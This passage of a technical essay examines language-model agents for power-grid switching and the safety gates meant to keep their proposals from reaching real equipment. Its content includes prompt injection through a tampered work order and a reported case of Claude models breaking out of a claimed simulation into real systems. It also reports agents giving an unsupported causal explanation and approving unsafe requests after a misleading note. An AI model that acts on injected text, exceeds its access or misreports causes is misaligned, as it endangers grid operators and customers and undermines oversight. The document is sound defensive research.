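Suppose a fault has cut off five buses, as in one of the paper's test scenarios. The topology agent reads the network data and lists the five buses. The planner, a language model, receives this list with a description of the network and the available actions. It is told to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut demand only as a last resort. It has to answer with function calls in a fixed format, such as one that closes a particular tie switch. The executor checks that the call is well formed and does not make the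 power flow fail immediately, and then applies it to the copy of the network.

The validator analyses the copy again. This might show that the tie switch restores all five buses but loads a line to 108% of its rating. The validator then rejects the plan because of the new violation, returns the copy to its earlier state and starts another round of planning. The second plan might close the same switch and add a battery beyond the overloaded line. If the copy now has no violations, the summarizer writes an explanation and saves the case as a training example.

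The algorithm printed in the paper differs from this description because it has no rollback. If the software follows the printed version, the switch that the rejected plan closed stays closed while the planner works on the next plan. The printed version also returns the altered network after the last permitted round, even if violations remain.

In either version, an action can be rolled back only on the simulated copy of the grid. In 2006, dispatchers coupled the busbars at Landesbergen, and the relay at Wehrendorf tripped two seconds later, before they had time to undo the coupling.

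### Which judgments the solver makes

The language model decides which violations to deal with together, which switch to try, and when to stop switching and cut demand instead. The power-flow solver calculates the voltages and flows, and comparing these with the limits gives the list of remaining violations. A fluent but wrong argument from the model therefore can't remove an overloaded line from the list.

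But the solver checks only for the three kinds of violation on the list. Zhang and colleagues left out N-1 security. They also left out loops, although two of their three test networks are distribution feeders. Closing a tie switch without opening another switch often raises the voltages on a feeder, so the validator could approve a looped layout that the relays are not set up for.

The algorithm also does little to check the order of the moves. It analyses the network after every action, but only to stop early if no violations are left. A plan that overloads a line at its second step and relieves it at its third would pass.

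### Results on three networks

The tests used seven scenarios. The 30-bus transmission network had one scenario with five violations and one with a simpler overload. The CIGRE medium-voltage feeder, a small European benchmark, had one with 14 violations and one with five disconnected buses. The 69-bus feeder had two heavy-load scenarios, with 18 and 29 violations, and one with 13 disconnected buses.

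With GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner, Grid-Agent removed every violation in every scenario. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it succeeded 63% of the time, and with GPT-4.1 nano 44%. Neither figure is possible with one run per scenario, so the team presumably repeated some, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than six seconds on average, and the two largest models took more than 16. All six planners worked with the same solver and limits, and the validator could only reject bad plans, not supply good ones, so success rates differed because of the quality of the plans.

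It is hard to tell from these results how well the system would do at near-real-time switching. The planners can also add batteries, which an operator cannot install within seconds, and the paper does not report how many scenarios they solved by switching alone. The paper also claims to outperform traditional approaches, but its experiments compare the language models only with one another. The 69-bus feeder has eight controllable elements. If all eight were switches, a program could run a power flow on each of the 256 possible settings.

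### A correct repair with a wrong explanation

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that systems of this kind should report a number only if a trusted tool calculated it and it passed an explicit check. In their tests on a 118-bus network, GPT-5.5's line-flow estimates were off by an average of 99 MW without a solver and 0.0025 MW when it could call one.

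The same tutorial, from July 2026, describes GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o to diagnose and repair a network in a loop like Grid-Agent's. In its published example, the user asks it to disconnect line 2–3 and report any problems. The agent saves a copy of the network, disconnects the line and runs a power flow, which gives voltages of 1.07 at bus 5 and 1.09 at bus 7, both above the limit of 1.05. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators to 1.05, and a second power flow shows no violations. It reports that the outage of line 2–3 caused the high voltages.

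This explanation is probably wrong. Elsewhere in the tutorial, a related agent runs a power flow on the standard 14-bus network with every line in service, and buses 5 and 7 have the same voltages of 1.07 and 1.09. The voltage at bus 6 is also slightly too high. In the standard data for this network, two of the generators are set to hold voltages of 1.07 and 1.09. An operator who believed the explanation might put the line back, return the generators to their old settings and find the voltages as high as before.

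GridDebugAgent had saved a copy of the network from before the outage, so it could have tested its explanation by running one more power flow on that copy, but it never did. The rule about numbers did not prevent the mistake, because every voltage in the report was correct and only the causal claim had no calculation to support it.

Rojas and colleagues tested the agent on 13 scenarios for each of three networks. They compared it with a language model that had one attempt at a repair and no simulator.

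| Network | Repaired by GridDebugAgent | Repaired in one attempt without a simulator | Violations before and after GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 48, then 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128, then 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 321, then 162 |

The team counted a case as repaired if the power flow converged with no violations when they ran the solver on the final network, rather than relying on the agent's report. Simulation and repeated attempts clearly help, although the comparison does not separate their effects. Still, the agent repaired only 17 of the 39 cases, and the power flow did not converge at the end of four of the 13 runs on the 57-bus network. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

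The fall in total violations from 497 to 237 is harder to interpret. A plan that corrects two slightly low voltages but loads a line to 150% of its rating reduces the count from two to one, even though it puts the network in more danger. The agent can also cut demand, and the repair rate does not measure how much it cut.

### Tests with hidden scoring

An agent with a simulator also has to choose which cases to simulate, because it can miss dangers in the cases it doesn't run. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on eight versions of a 39-bus network with different loads and generator outputs. Each agent had to find the most dangerous double outages among 1,035 pairs of lines and transformers. It could run a DC power flow on 80 pairs and then had to submit a ranked list of up to 20. A hidden program calculated the results for all 1,035 pairs and scored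 the list, giving credit only for pairs the agent had simulated.

GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple script, which simulated the 80 pairs whose lines were carrying the most power before the outage, found 52%. GPT-5.5 could have done the same, because one of its tools produced this ranking. Three smaller models found between 1% and 8%, and random choice found 8%. One of the three, Command-R, simulated several of the worst pairs but submitted a list in only one of its eight runs. The agents could also adjust the generators to make the outages less severe, but no language model tried.

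An agent doesn't need to choose which pairs of lines to test on a network this small, because a computer can run all 1,035 DC calculations in seconds. The choice matters more on large networks, since one with 1,000 lines has 499,500 pairs. AC calculations and simulations over time also take longer than DC calculations.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on stability simulations. The agents had to pick the three worst of ten short circuits, simulate them and test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all ten of their runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed nine, Haiku 4.5 completed seven, and a small Qwen model completed none. Haiku and Qwen failed mostly because they had trouble operating the simulator. These scores are much better than those for double outages, but the task was easier because the prompt set out the seven steps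 to follow and there were only ten short circuits to choose from.

Remedies need their own simulation, as one result from these runs shows. For the worst short circuit, adding a synchronous condenser (a rotating machine that supports the voltage) at bus 26 lowered the severity score from 1 (unstable) to 0.08. Adding a second one at bus 4 raised the score to 0.93. The median run took about 6 to 12 minutes, depending on the model, which is too slow for near-real-time use.

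### An agent with both kinds of check

In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's feeder tests, the language models had their own simulator and were also subject to a gate they did not control. The simulator used the models' incoming reports, some of which were wrong or missing, to estimate whether a switch was safe to close. The gate instead ran an AC power flow on the true state of the simulated feeder.

Taking away the models' simulator made almost no difference to their scores, which ranged from 0, for a plan as good as the best one the researchers knew of, to 1, for a plan no better than doing nothing. The five models' average scores changed by between −0.021 and +0.001, so if anything they did slightly better without it. The gate kept every unsafe action from taking effect, but it also blocked 564 actions that would have caused no physical violation. An operator's gate could not do quite as well,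 because it would have to work from a state estimate rather than the true state.

A gate also doesn't make a model good at proposing actions. In the worst 5% of runs, every model scored above 0.8, which means many customers waited almost as long for power as if nobody had acted.

Another design keeps the language model away from live commands. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a switching program by reinforcement learning and uses a language model to correct the stored records of the program's unsafe or poor actions. A simulator checks each correction before it enters the training data. On simulated 36- and 118-bus networks, the program caused fewer overloads and voltage violations than programs trained without the corrections. The switching program still proposes live actions, so they need a feasibility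 check just as a language model's would.

### TwinGridShield's release rule

Zhang, Saber and colleagues write that a live version of Grid-Agent would need human oversight and a period of advisory use. They do not describe what would separate its executor from real switches. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) is designed around this separation. The language model can read the network's state and propose commands, but only the gate can pass them to the equipment.

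The main threat Rafy considers is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A tampered work order might tell the model to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command would be well formed and name a real line. TwinGridShield treats the model as a source of arbitrary commands and tests what each one would do to the network, without trying to recognize the malicious text.

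The gate accepts four kinds of command: open one line, change a generator's output, cut part of the load at a bus, or do nothing. Closing a line is not on the list, so this version could not restore supply after a fault. For a network in state x and a proposed command a, the release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise

where f̂(x, a) is the state after the command, as a DC power flow predicts it, and S is the set of states that satisfy the limits. In these states the network is connected, every line is within its rating, every generator is within its range, and the load cut off stays within two budgets, one for all customers and one for critical ones. If G is 1, the gate releases the command. If G is 0, nothing happens to the equipment, and a person or a separately certified controller receives a list of the limits that the command would have broken.

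In the example of the town with three lines and 180 MW of demand, the gate would release a command to open one line but reject a command to open a second.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Rafy proves that no released command takes the network outside S, under three assumptions:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. The prediction f̂ is exactly right for every quantity that the limits use.

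If the gate releases a command, the predicted state satisfies the limits, by the release rule. By the third assumption, the real state matches the predicted one in every quantity the limits use, so it satisfies them too. By the first two assumptions, commands can reach the equipment only through the gate. The proof does not depend on the language model, so it holds for any model and any prompt, including a malicious one.

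The difficulty is therefore all in the assumptions. The first two concern access, and a utility can test them by looking for other routes to the equipment, such as a vendor's maintenance connection. The third is never exactly true, least of all with a DC model. In the earlier example of a town at the end of two long lines, opening one line passes the DC check even though the voltage would collapse. TwinGridShield would release that command because S contains no voltage limits.

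S does not include N-1 security either. After dispatchers opened the Conneforde-Diele line in 2006, the network stayed within its ordinary limits for almost half an hour, so a gate with this rule would probably have allowed it to be opened.

The guarantee also holds only if the gate tests each command against the current state. Suppose the model sends two commands in quick succession, each opening a different one of the town's three lines. If the gate tests both against the state in which all three are closed, each passes, and together they leave 180 MW on the last line. The gate has to handle one command at a time and update the state before it tests the next. Rafy tested only single commands and lists sequences as future work.

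### The test on 14 buses

The main experiment used the standard 14-bus network, with varying loads and with line ratings that Rafy assigned for the purpose. No language model took part. A random generator stood in for one under attack, set to pick an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it produced 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. The 84% is therefore a setting of the experiment and no indication of how often a real model would follow malicious instructions. Rafy ran the same proposals through four kinds of protection:

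| Protection | Unsafe commands released in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Check that the command is well formed | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

Checking the format made no difference because every command was well formed. The text filter caught attacks that contained phrases on its list but missed disguised instructions and false procedures in retrieved documents. TwinGridShield also released every safe command, and its median decision time was 0.18 milliseconds.

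The count of zero unsafe releases is less impressive than it looks. To count them, Rafy labelled each command as safe or unsafe using the same DC model, loads, ratings and limits as the gate, so the gate rejects exactly the commands labelled unsafe. Unless the software had a programming error, the count had to be zero, however many trials there were and however poor the DC model was.

This makes it a conformance test, which shows that the software applies its own rule correctly. It can find a reversed inequality or a wrong line number in the gate's code, but not a mistake that the gate and the labels share. In Trashchenkov's work with the benchmark of small engineering tasks, self-consistency checks similarly missed a bug in the scoring program. The bug was discovered only when outside agents attempted the tasks, because a task that every agent fails may itself be faulty.

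Rafy acknowledges all this and treats a second experiment, in which the gate's data were wrong, as the main evidence. A separate question is how much 500 clean trials could prove if the labels were independent.

### Wrong loads and wrong ratings

In the second experiment, the gate kept its original data while Rafy changed the network used to determine whether a command was actually unsafe. In one version, the true load at each bus differed from the measured load by a random amount up to a maximum. In the other, every line's true rating was the same percentage below its modelled rating. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

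| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much | Ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

The three-line town shows why wrong ratings do more harm than wrong loads. The gate calculates that each remaining line will carry 90 MW after one opens. If the true ratings are 80 MW, both lines are overloaded every time. If the ratings are right but the loads are wrong, opening the line is unsafe only when the town draws more than 200 MW, 11% above the measured 180 MW. If the 180 MW is a single load with a random error of up to 20% either way, this happens 22% of the time. If it is the sum of four equal loads with independent errors, the errors partly cancel and it happens 2.6% of the time. Real load errors may cancel less well, for example if a heatwave raises demand everywhere at once.

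Ratings can be wrong by this much in practice. In 2006, the relay at Wehrendorf was set to disconnect the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line at a current 18% below the maximum E.ON Netz accepted.

The table excludes trials in which the changed network was already outside its limits before the command. With ratings 20% lower, this excluded 159 of the 1,000 trials. In these cases an operator urgently needs help, but the gate, using the wrong ratings, would have classified the network as within its limits.

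Rafy also found that neither version blocked any safe commands. For the ratings, no other result was possible, because a flow that exceeds the modelled rating also exceeds a lower true one. The gate would block some safe commands if the utility added a safety margin. For example, if the gate counted only 80% of each modelled rating, it would catch every overload caused by ratings up to 20% too high. But if the town's lines really can carry their modelled 100 MW each, the gate would also forbid opening one whenever demand was above 160 MW, even though the remaining lines could carry up to 200 MW. The margin also has to be at least as large as the error, which the operator may not know without measurements independent of the gate's own data.

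### Separation by access rights

Instructing a language model to work only on the simulated copy may not keep it away from a utility's real switches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation without internet access, broke into real systems because of a configuration error. A similar error in the instructions does much less harm if the program that runs the model has no credentials for the real equipment.

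The model and the gate would need to run under separate accounts. The model's account could read the network's state and submit proposals, but only the gate's account could send commands. The model's account also could not change the gate's code, limits or network model. Otherwise an attacker could use the model to raise a line's recorded rating and then open a neighbouring line with a command that passes the check.

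TwinGridShield also logs its decisions. Each record includes a digest, a short code calculated from that record and the previous digest. If someone later changes a "reject" to an "allow", the digests no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every digest from the altered record onward, so the utility has to store some digests elsewhere from time to time.

### Interlocking, simplex and shielding

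Engineers separated proposals from execution long before language models existed. In a substation, an isolating switch cannot safely interrupt a load current, so a mechanical or electrical interlock holds it closed until the circuit breaker next to it is open. Since the nineteenth century, railways have used interlocking to prevent a signaller from setting a signal to proceed until the points along the route are locked in position and the signals for conflicting routes are set to stop. The interlock works the same way whoever pulls the lever, just as TwinGridShield applies the same rule to every proposer.

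Interlocks usually depend on the positions of nearby equipment, not on power flow, so they would not have blocked the opening of the Conneforde-Diele line. But they also don't use load measurements or line ratings, so the errors in Rafy's second experiment would not affect them. A utility that added a gate for a language model would therefore have good reason to keep its interlocks.

The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, offers a better way to handle rejected actions. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor lets the capable controller act as long as the simple one could still recover from the result, and otherwise switches control to the simple one. When TwinGridShield rejects an action, it normally leaves the grid as it is and alerts a person. Where inaction is unsafe, as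 it can be in a wildfire shutoff, a verified scheme for disconnecting load could serve as the simple controller.

Shielding, which Rafy cites as a predecessor, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Software uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe in each state. An action is safe only if the learning program can keep following the safety rule whatever the environment does next. The shield can offer the program only safe actions, much like LARA's catalogue, or replace an unsafe action after the program chooses it.

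TwinGridShield's rule checks only one step ahead. It allows the opening of one of the town's three lines, even though this leaves the network no longer N-1 secure. A shield whose model included line faults would block the opening. Computing a full shield for a large network is impractical because there are too many states, but an N-1 check provides part of the same protection by testing the loss of each single component. On the 14-bus network, which has 20 lines and transformers, this check would take about 20 DC calculations per opening, or less than four milliseconds at 0.18 milliseconds each.

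## When the checker and the model rely on the same wrong data

A gate that checks N-1 security takes its loads from the state estimate and its lines from the network model, and the language model usually uses the same two sources. Suppose the town with three 100 MW lines drew 95 MW last night, its meters then stopped updating, and demand has since risen to 180 MW. The language model proposes opening one line for maintenance. According to the old readings, losing a second line would leave 95 MW on the third, so the gate releases the proposal. The third line would actually have to carry 180 MW. The gate's approval added no assurance because it was based on the same old readings as the proposal.

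In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) uses the term "shared-evidence failure" for cases where wrong measurements or records lead a gate to approve an action that actually breaks the limits. The cause can be an attack or an ordinary mistake, and an operator who approves the action from the same screens is no better able to detect the error.

NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a software fault, after an update to a network model, that let a state estimator keep producing solutions from power readings that had stopped updating. This was harder to notice than MISO's problem in 2003, when the estimator failed to solve and so alerted the analyst. After the later incident, the company set alarms for measurements that do not update for 15 minutes and for switch positions that do not update for an hour, according to Hatch (2022), in *NERC Lessons Learned*.

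Alarms like these are needed because old readings can be consistent with one another. Last night's voltages and flows satisfy the network equations as well as tonight's do. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, trained a program to find errors in the messages that forecasting, estimation and control programs pass to one another on a simulated feeder. The program compares each message with the measurements and a network model, but it missed most messages that were coherent and out of date.

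### An experiment on solar power

Xia's experiment concerns how much solar power to release on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar systems, and involves no switching. Solar power raises the voltage where it enters the feeder, so on a sunny day the operator caps the output of some systems. A request to raise the caps for a group of two to five systems is unsafe if the voltage anywhere would then fall outside 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value.

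The simulation has a true feeder, which determines what happens, and the operator's network model of it, which comes from records that may be wrong. The gate has access only to the network model. By contrast, the gate in Rafy's main test shared its model with the safety labels, and Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's gate used the true state.

The lesson also applies to switching, because the standard check works the same way whether the action raises a cap or closes a switch. Software takes the present state from the estimate, adds the change that the network model predicts, and compares the result with a limit. If the estimate or the network model is wrong, the result can be wrong too. Checks on switching probably rely even more on the records, because the predicted change depends on which lines the network model shows as in service.

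Equipment that controls real breakers has failed in this way. A sync-check relay lets a breaker close only if the voltages on its two sides match. NERC's *Unintended Consequences of Altering Protection System Wiring to Accommodate Failing Equipment* (2022) describes a substation where the device that measured one line's voltage was failing. Staff left it connected and wired the relay to a healthy line nearby. The device broke down that evening and caused a fault. The breakers should have reclosed once and then stayed open, but they closed into the fault seven times because the relay was receiving an accurate, normal reading from a line that the fault had not affected. One breaker stopped only because it had run out of air pressure.

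### Independent meters and a trial step

The standard check in the experiment runs an AC power flow from the state estimate. It also applies bad-data tests, which look for readings that do not fit the rest. With correct data it is accurate, approving 3% of unsafe requests and rejecting 3% of safe ones. Xia adds a second check that uses customers' smart meters, whose readings reach the operator by a separate route. For each chosen meter j, the request must satisfy

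yⱼ + Δvⱼ ≤ V_max

where yⱼ is the voltage that the meter reads now, Δvⱼ is the rise that the network model predicts, and V_max is 1.05. The full version adds a small tolerance on the right, which was zero in the main tests.

For example, suppose the state estimate puts a bus at 1.030 and the request would raise it by 0.014. The standard check calculates 1.044 and approves the request. If a meter at the bus reads 1.041, the new check calculates 1.055 and rejects the request.

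The new check uses the meter reading directly, so a wrong estimate cannot outweigh it. Adding the reading to the state estimator and rerunning the standard check may not have the same effect. The estimator computes the best fit to all its data, so a single reading may change the estimate only slightly.

The gate reads only four meters per request, and Xia chooses them by ranking the points by predicted voltage rise. This rise depends mainly on the request and the network model, which calculates it from the caps that the operator has set rather than the output that the solar systems report. A ranking by predicted voltage would depend on the estimate, and could leave out the worst bus if the estimate wrongly put it at 1.020.

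A single meter reading cannot correct an error in the predicted rise, so the new check also includes a trial step. It applies a quarter or half of the requested action, reads the meters again and compares the change in the readings with the prediction. A meter that always reads 0.003 too high does not affect this comparison, because the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other.

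A switch is either open or closed, so this part of the remedy works only for actions that operators can divide into steps. An operator who plans to move three groups of customers to a neighbouring feeder can move one, compare the measured change in current with the prediction, and then decide about the others. Dispatchers could not have coupled the busbars at Landesbergen in steps in 2006. An accurate reading of the current would not have prevented that mistake either, because the dispatchers were wrong about how much the current would change.

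### Errors in ordinary records

A utility's records can be wrong even if nobody has attacked it. The table shows how often each check approved an unsafe request when one record was wrong. The last column shows the standard check with a safety margin, which lowers the limit from 1.05 to 1.045.

| Wrong record | Standard check | New check | Standard check with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of a solar system | 42% | 12% | 13% |
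| Impedance of a side branch | 24% | 10% | 0% |
| Solar system's voltage control off, recorded as on | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| Voltage regulator one step higher than reported | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Capacitor bank on, recorded as off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Position of switches | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Xia chose requests that would bring the highest voltage close to the limit, on one side or the other, because those are the hardest to judge. The 42% figure therefore does not apply to all releases a utility might make with a wrong phase label. When the voltage is further from the limit, a small error rarely changes the decision. In Bahi and Masrur's simulations, which did not select for difficult cases, only 3 of 257 errors planted in the forecasts and estimates led to an unsafe action.

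Wrong phase labels caused the most harm. A feeder has three phases, which are separate conductors with their own voltages, and most houses connect to one of them. Suppose two neighbouring solar systems are both on phase A, but the records put the second on phase B. Releasing either system raises the voltage of its own phase by 0.012 and has a negligible effect on the others. Releasing both therefore raises phase A by 0.024, from 1.030 to 1.054, but the model predicts a rise of 0.012 on each of phases A and B.

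Reading the meters does not reveal the problem. The meter at the first house reads 1.030, and adding 0.012 gives 1.042, which passes. The meter at the second house is also on phase A and reads 1.030, but the records list it under phase B, so the software adds the rise predicted for phase B and gets 1.042 again. The meters have their own communication route, but the labels needed to interpret their readings come from the same records as the network model. In the experiment, the meter check alone let 28% of the unsafe requests through.

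The trial step can catch this error. If the gate releases half the power, the model predicts a rise of 0.006 and the meters show 0.012. The random error in the difference between two readings is about 0.0014, so the gap of 0.006 is clearly larger than the random error. If the gate releases a quarter of the power, the gap is 0.003, which is only about twice the random error and could be due to chance.

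The gate takes the half step only if the voltage would stay well below the limit even with a rise 1.5 times as large as predicted. Requests that start closer to the limit get the smaller step. The test is therefore weakest where a wrong prediction is most likely to matter. Most of the unsafe requests that the new check missed had received the smaller step. A larger step would detect more errors, but it might itself push the voltage over the limit.

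Wrong phase labels are common. In *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries* (2019), Blakely and Reno examined the records of a utility in the north-eastern United States. They grouped customers by their meters' voltage histories, because voltages on the same phase tend to rise and fall together, and assigned each group the phase on most of its labels. On one feeder with about 1,000 customers, roughly 9% of the labels appeared to be wrong, and on each of two other feeders about 18% did. Street-level photographs confirmed some of the errors. On one side branch, all 15 customers seemed to have the wrong label.

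A utility could use this method to correct its labels before a gate relies on them. The corrected labels would be more trustworthy, but they would still depend partly on the old records because the method assumes that most labels in each group are right.

As the margin column shows, lowering the limit by 0.005 worked about as well as the new check against wrong phase labels and better against three of the other errors. It also needs no meters or trial steps. Its disadvantage is the number of safe requests it rejects.

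### Wrong switch positions

In the switch error, the case most relevant to switching actions, the records showed the feeder's normal layout while one section was receiving power through a tie switch. Without bad-data tests, the AC check approved 44% of the unsafe requests. With the tests it approved none, because the measured flows did not fit the recorded layout. But it also rejected every safe request, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the record. When the error was a wrong capacitor status instead, it rejected 57% of the safe requests.

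This wastes some solar energy on a sunny afternoon, but after a storm it could mean that a gate rejects every plan for restoring supply because a crew moved a switch by hand and nobody updated the network model. The right response is to find the incorrect record, so the gate should report both that the action failed and that the data are inconsistent.

Bad-data tests also cannot detect every wrong switch position. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024), a thesis on state estimation, gives the example of two switches in series. If one is open, no current flows through either, so the measurements are the same whether the other is open or closed.

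Suppose that two switches in series separate two feeders, and the records show both as open, but the second is really closed. According to the model, closing the first changes nothing, because the second still separates the feeders. In reality, closing it joins them, which could be dangerous. Customers' meters can't reveal the error beforehand, because they read the same voltages whether the second switch is open or closed. To detect it, the operator needs a voltage sensor on the section between the switches or someone to inspect the second switch. Bonneville's rule that staff stop when they find a switch in an unexpected position protects against this error only if they check the second switch too.

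Independent meters also do not show whether a limit is right. The voltage band is a published standard, but a line rating is another record that can be wrong. Measuring the current on the line would not have prevented the unsafe releases in Rafy's test with wrong ratings.

### Falsified data

When Xia deliberately falsified data, the standard check approved 95% of unsafe requests and the new check approved 3.1%. Attacks adapted to the new check raised its approval rate for unsafe requests to 20%. These attacks came from a fixed set of candidates, so a more resourceful attacker might exceed 20%.

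A safety margin gave much less protection against an attack than against ordinary mistakes. The main argument for independent meters is therefore strongest for utilities that take the threat of attack seriously. Utilities worried only about wrong records should compare the cost of the meters with that of a margin.

### Safe requests that the gate rejects

When all the data were correct, the new check rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the standard check and 51% for the standard check with the margin. Every safe request in the experiment would have brought the highest voltage to within 1% of the limit. The meter check alone rejected 56% of those that came within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that stayed more than 0.75% below it.

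Most of these rejections come from errors in the meters. Suppose a request would actually bring a bus to 1.048. The simulated meters have a typical error of about 0.003, and a reading at least 0.002 too high would cause a rejection. This happens about 26% of the time with one meter. With four meters, each at a bus that would reach 1.048, at least one would cause a rejection about 70% of the time. When Xia increased the number of readings per request from one to 16, the new check detected more unsafe requests, but its rejections of safe ones rose from 11% to 37%. More accurate meters would reduce both kinds of mistake.

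Whether rejecting 22% of safe requests is acceptable also depends on how many requests are unsafe. About half were unsafe in the experiment. If only 10 of 1,000 requests near the limit were unsafe, the new check would reject nearly all of them and about 218 safe ones, so more than 95% of its rejections would be unnecessary. Xia suggests using the new check only when the standard check predicts a result close to the limit. This would also save time, since getting a meter reading on request takes minutes.

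Other kinds of gate have the same problem. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four rule-based gates to a simulated airline's booking system, where language models handled customers' requests. The gate on cancellations was right in all 161 of its rejections, while another gate was right in only about 5% of its rejections. A combined figure would have hidden this difference, so a utility should count justified and unjustified rejections separately for each limit.

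### Claude models with access to independent meters

On 4 November 2026, Xia tested three current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as proposers on the same feeder. The models could run the state estimate and the network model, read up to 12 smart meters, and try part of a request. They could then approve all or part of the request, reject it, or pass it to a person. The tools labelled each result with its source. The test used 50 cases with correct data, 50 with falsified data and 50 with wrong phase labels.

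The models failed less often than the standard check, although Xia expected them to fail as often because they had the same estimate and the same network model. Without a gate, the models read independent meters in 89% to 100% of the trials. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced, rejected or escalated the request. They caused no violations in 174 trials with unsafe requests and falsified data, while a simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request.

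The models did this without being told to, which is a good result, but the set-up helped. The source labels made it easy to notice that the meters provided a second check, and the attacks did not adapt to how the models behaved.

A misleading note that verification was unnecessary, attached to the request, changed some decisions. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading any meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the solar systems the request came from and none where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Sonnet's mistake resembles the one at the substation, where the relay had an accurate voltage from the wrong place, and is a reason to have the gate select the meters.

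Wrong phase labels led to violations in four of 23 unsafe requests for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus. Xia then added the steps of the new check to the prompt, and the counts became one for Haiku, four for Sonnet and two for Opus. Differences this small could be chance, but the results show no sign that the instructions helped overall. A script that followed the written steps exactly let six of the 23 requests through, because the steps were simpler than the gate's statistical tests.

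In these trials, the models' decisions without the gate caused eight violations. Applying the gate to those decisions removed seven and added none. The remaining violation was a partial release that reached 1.0524.

The models were also more cautious than they needed to be. On safe requests with correct data, they released 68% to 76% of the power, while the script that trusted the estimate released 96% when the gate checked its decisions. The script had slightly more violations than the models behind the same gate, with two of 23 unsafe requests getting through under wrong phase labels. For this task, a script behind a good gate was a reasonable alternative to a language model.

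A model tried part of a request in 1,027 trials. In seven of them, the trial step itself pushed the voltage over the limit, by at most 0.07%. A trial step is an action on the real network, so it has to pass the gate like any other action.

### The checker as an option and as a requirement

A day later, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the complete new check as a tool. In one version of the test, using it was optional. In the other, the feeder accepted a decision only if it carried a code from the checker for exactly those caps. Xia also ran two scripts through the same tests. The table shows violations out of 164 unsafe requests and the share of power released on safe ones.

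| Proposer | Checker | Used the checker | Violations | Safe power released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Optional | 93% | 10 | 77% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Required | 100% | 12 | 72% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Optional | 100% | 11 | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Required | 100% | 14 | 79% |
| Script that submits only checked decisions | Either | 68% | 11 | 77% |
| Script that never checks | Optional | 0% | 72 | 97% |
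| Script that never checks | Required | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Making the checker mandatory did not reduce the models' violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. The models already used the checker nearly every time, and every violation came from a decision it had approved, except for one trial step that went slightly over the limit. Nearly all the violations involved wrong phase labels. When the labels were wrong, 44 of the 135 decisions that passed after a quarter step were unsafe, compared with one of 119 after a half step. Better evidence about the phases would have prevented far more violations than stricter enforcement.

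This is an argument against assuming that enforcement matters most. However, it depends on the models usually checking, which has been observed only in a few hundred trials with one family of models and one kind of misleading note. The models submitted 23 approvals without a matching code, and none caused a violation. With so few, the true violation rate for such approvals could still be as high as about 12%. A utility that makes 100 switching decisions a day with a model that checks 93% of the time would carry out about seven of them unchecked.

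The gates that Reddy and colleagues tested read only data that the language model could also read, so they gave no protection against wrong data. Enforcement still raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% for GPT-5.2, although the team replicated only the GPT-4o mini result. The data in the booking system were correct, but the models broke a written rule they had been given. A gate can prevent that kind of mistake even when it reads the same data as the model. In Xia's second test, enforcement had little to correct because the models rarely skipped the check.

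The script that never checks represents any proposer whose habits the utility cannot rely on, such as an untested new model or one that an attacker has manipulated. Enforcement is meant for these cases. The script caused 72 violations when the checker was optional and none when it was required.

It also released no power, because it never requested the code. This resulted from how the requirement worked, and a utility can avoid it. In the earlier test, the gate ran automatically on every decision, and a similar script released 96% of the safe power. A gate for switching actions should likewise check each proposal when it arrives, without waiting for a request.

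## Operator approval in the control room

After a gate has passed a switching action, a person in the control room usually still has to approve it. This step is much older than language models. Operators have always made mistakes, and utilities have developed several ways to catch errors before anyone moves a switch.

### How operators approve switching today

Planned switching starts with a written order, a numbered list of moves that the crew carries out in sequence. For the five-bus ring with line 3–4 normally open, an order to supply bus 3 from the other side might read:

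1. Check that nobody holds a clearance on line 3–4.
2. Close the switch on 3–4 and report the time.
3. Check that 3–4 is carrying current.
4. Open the switch on 2–3 and report the time.

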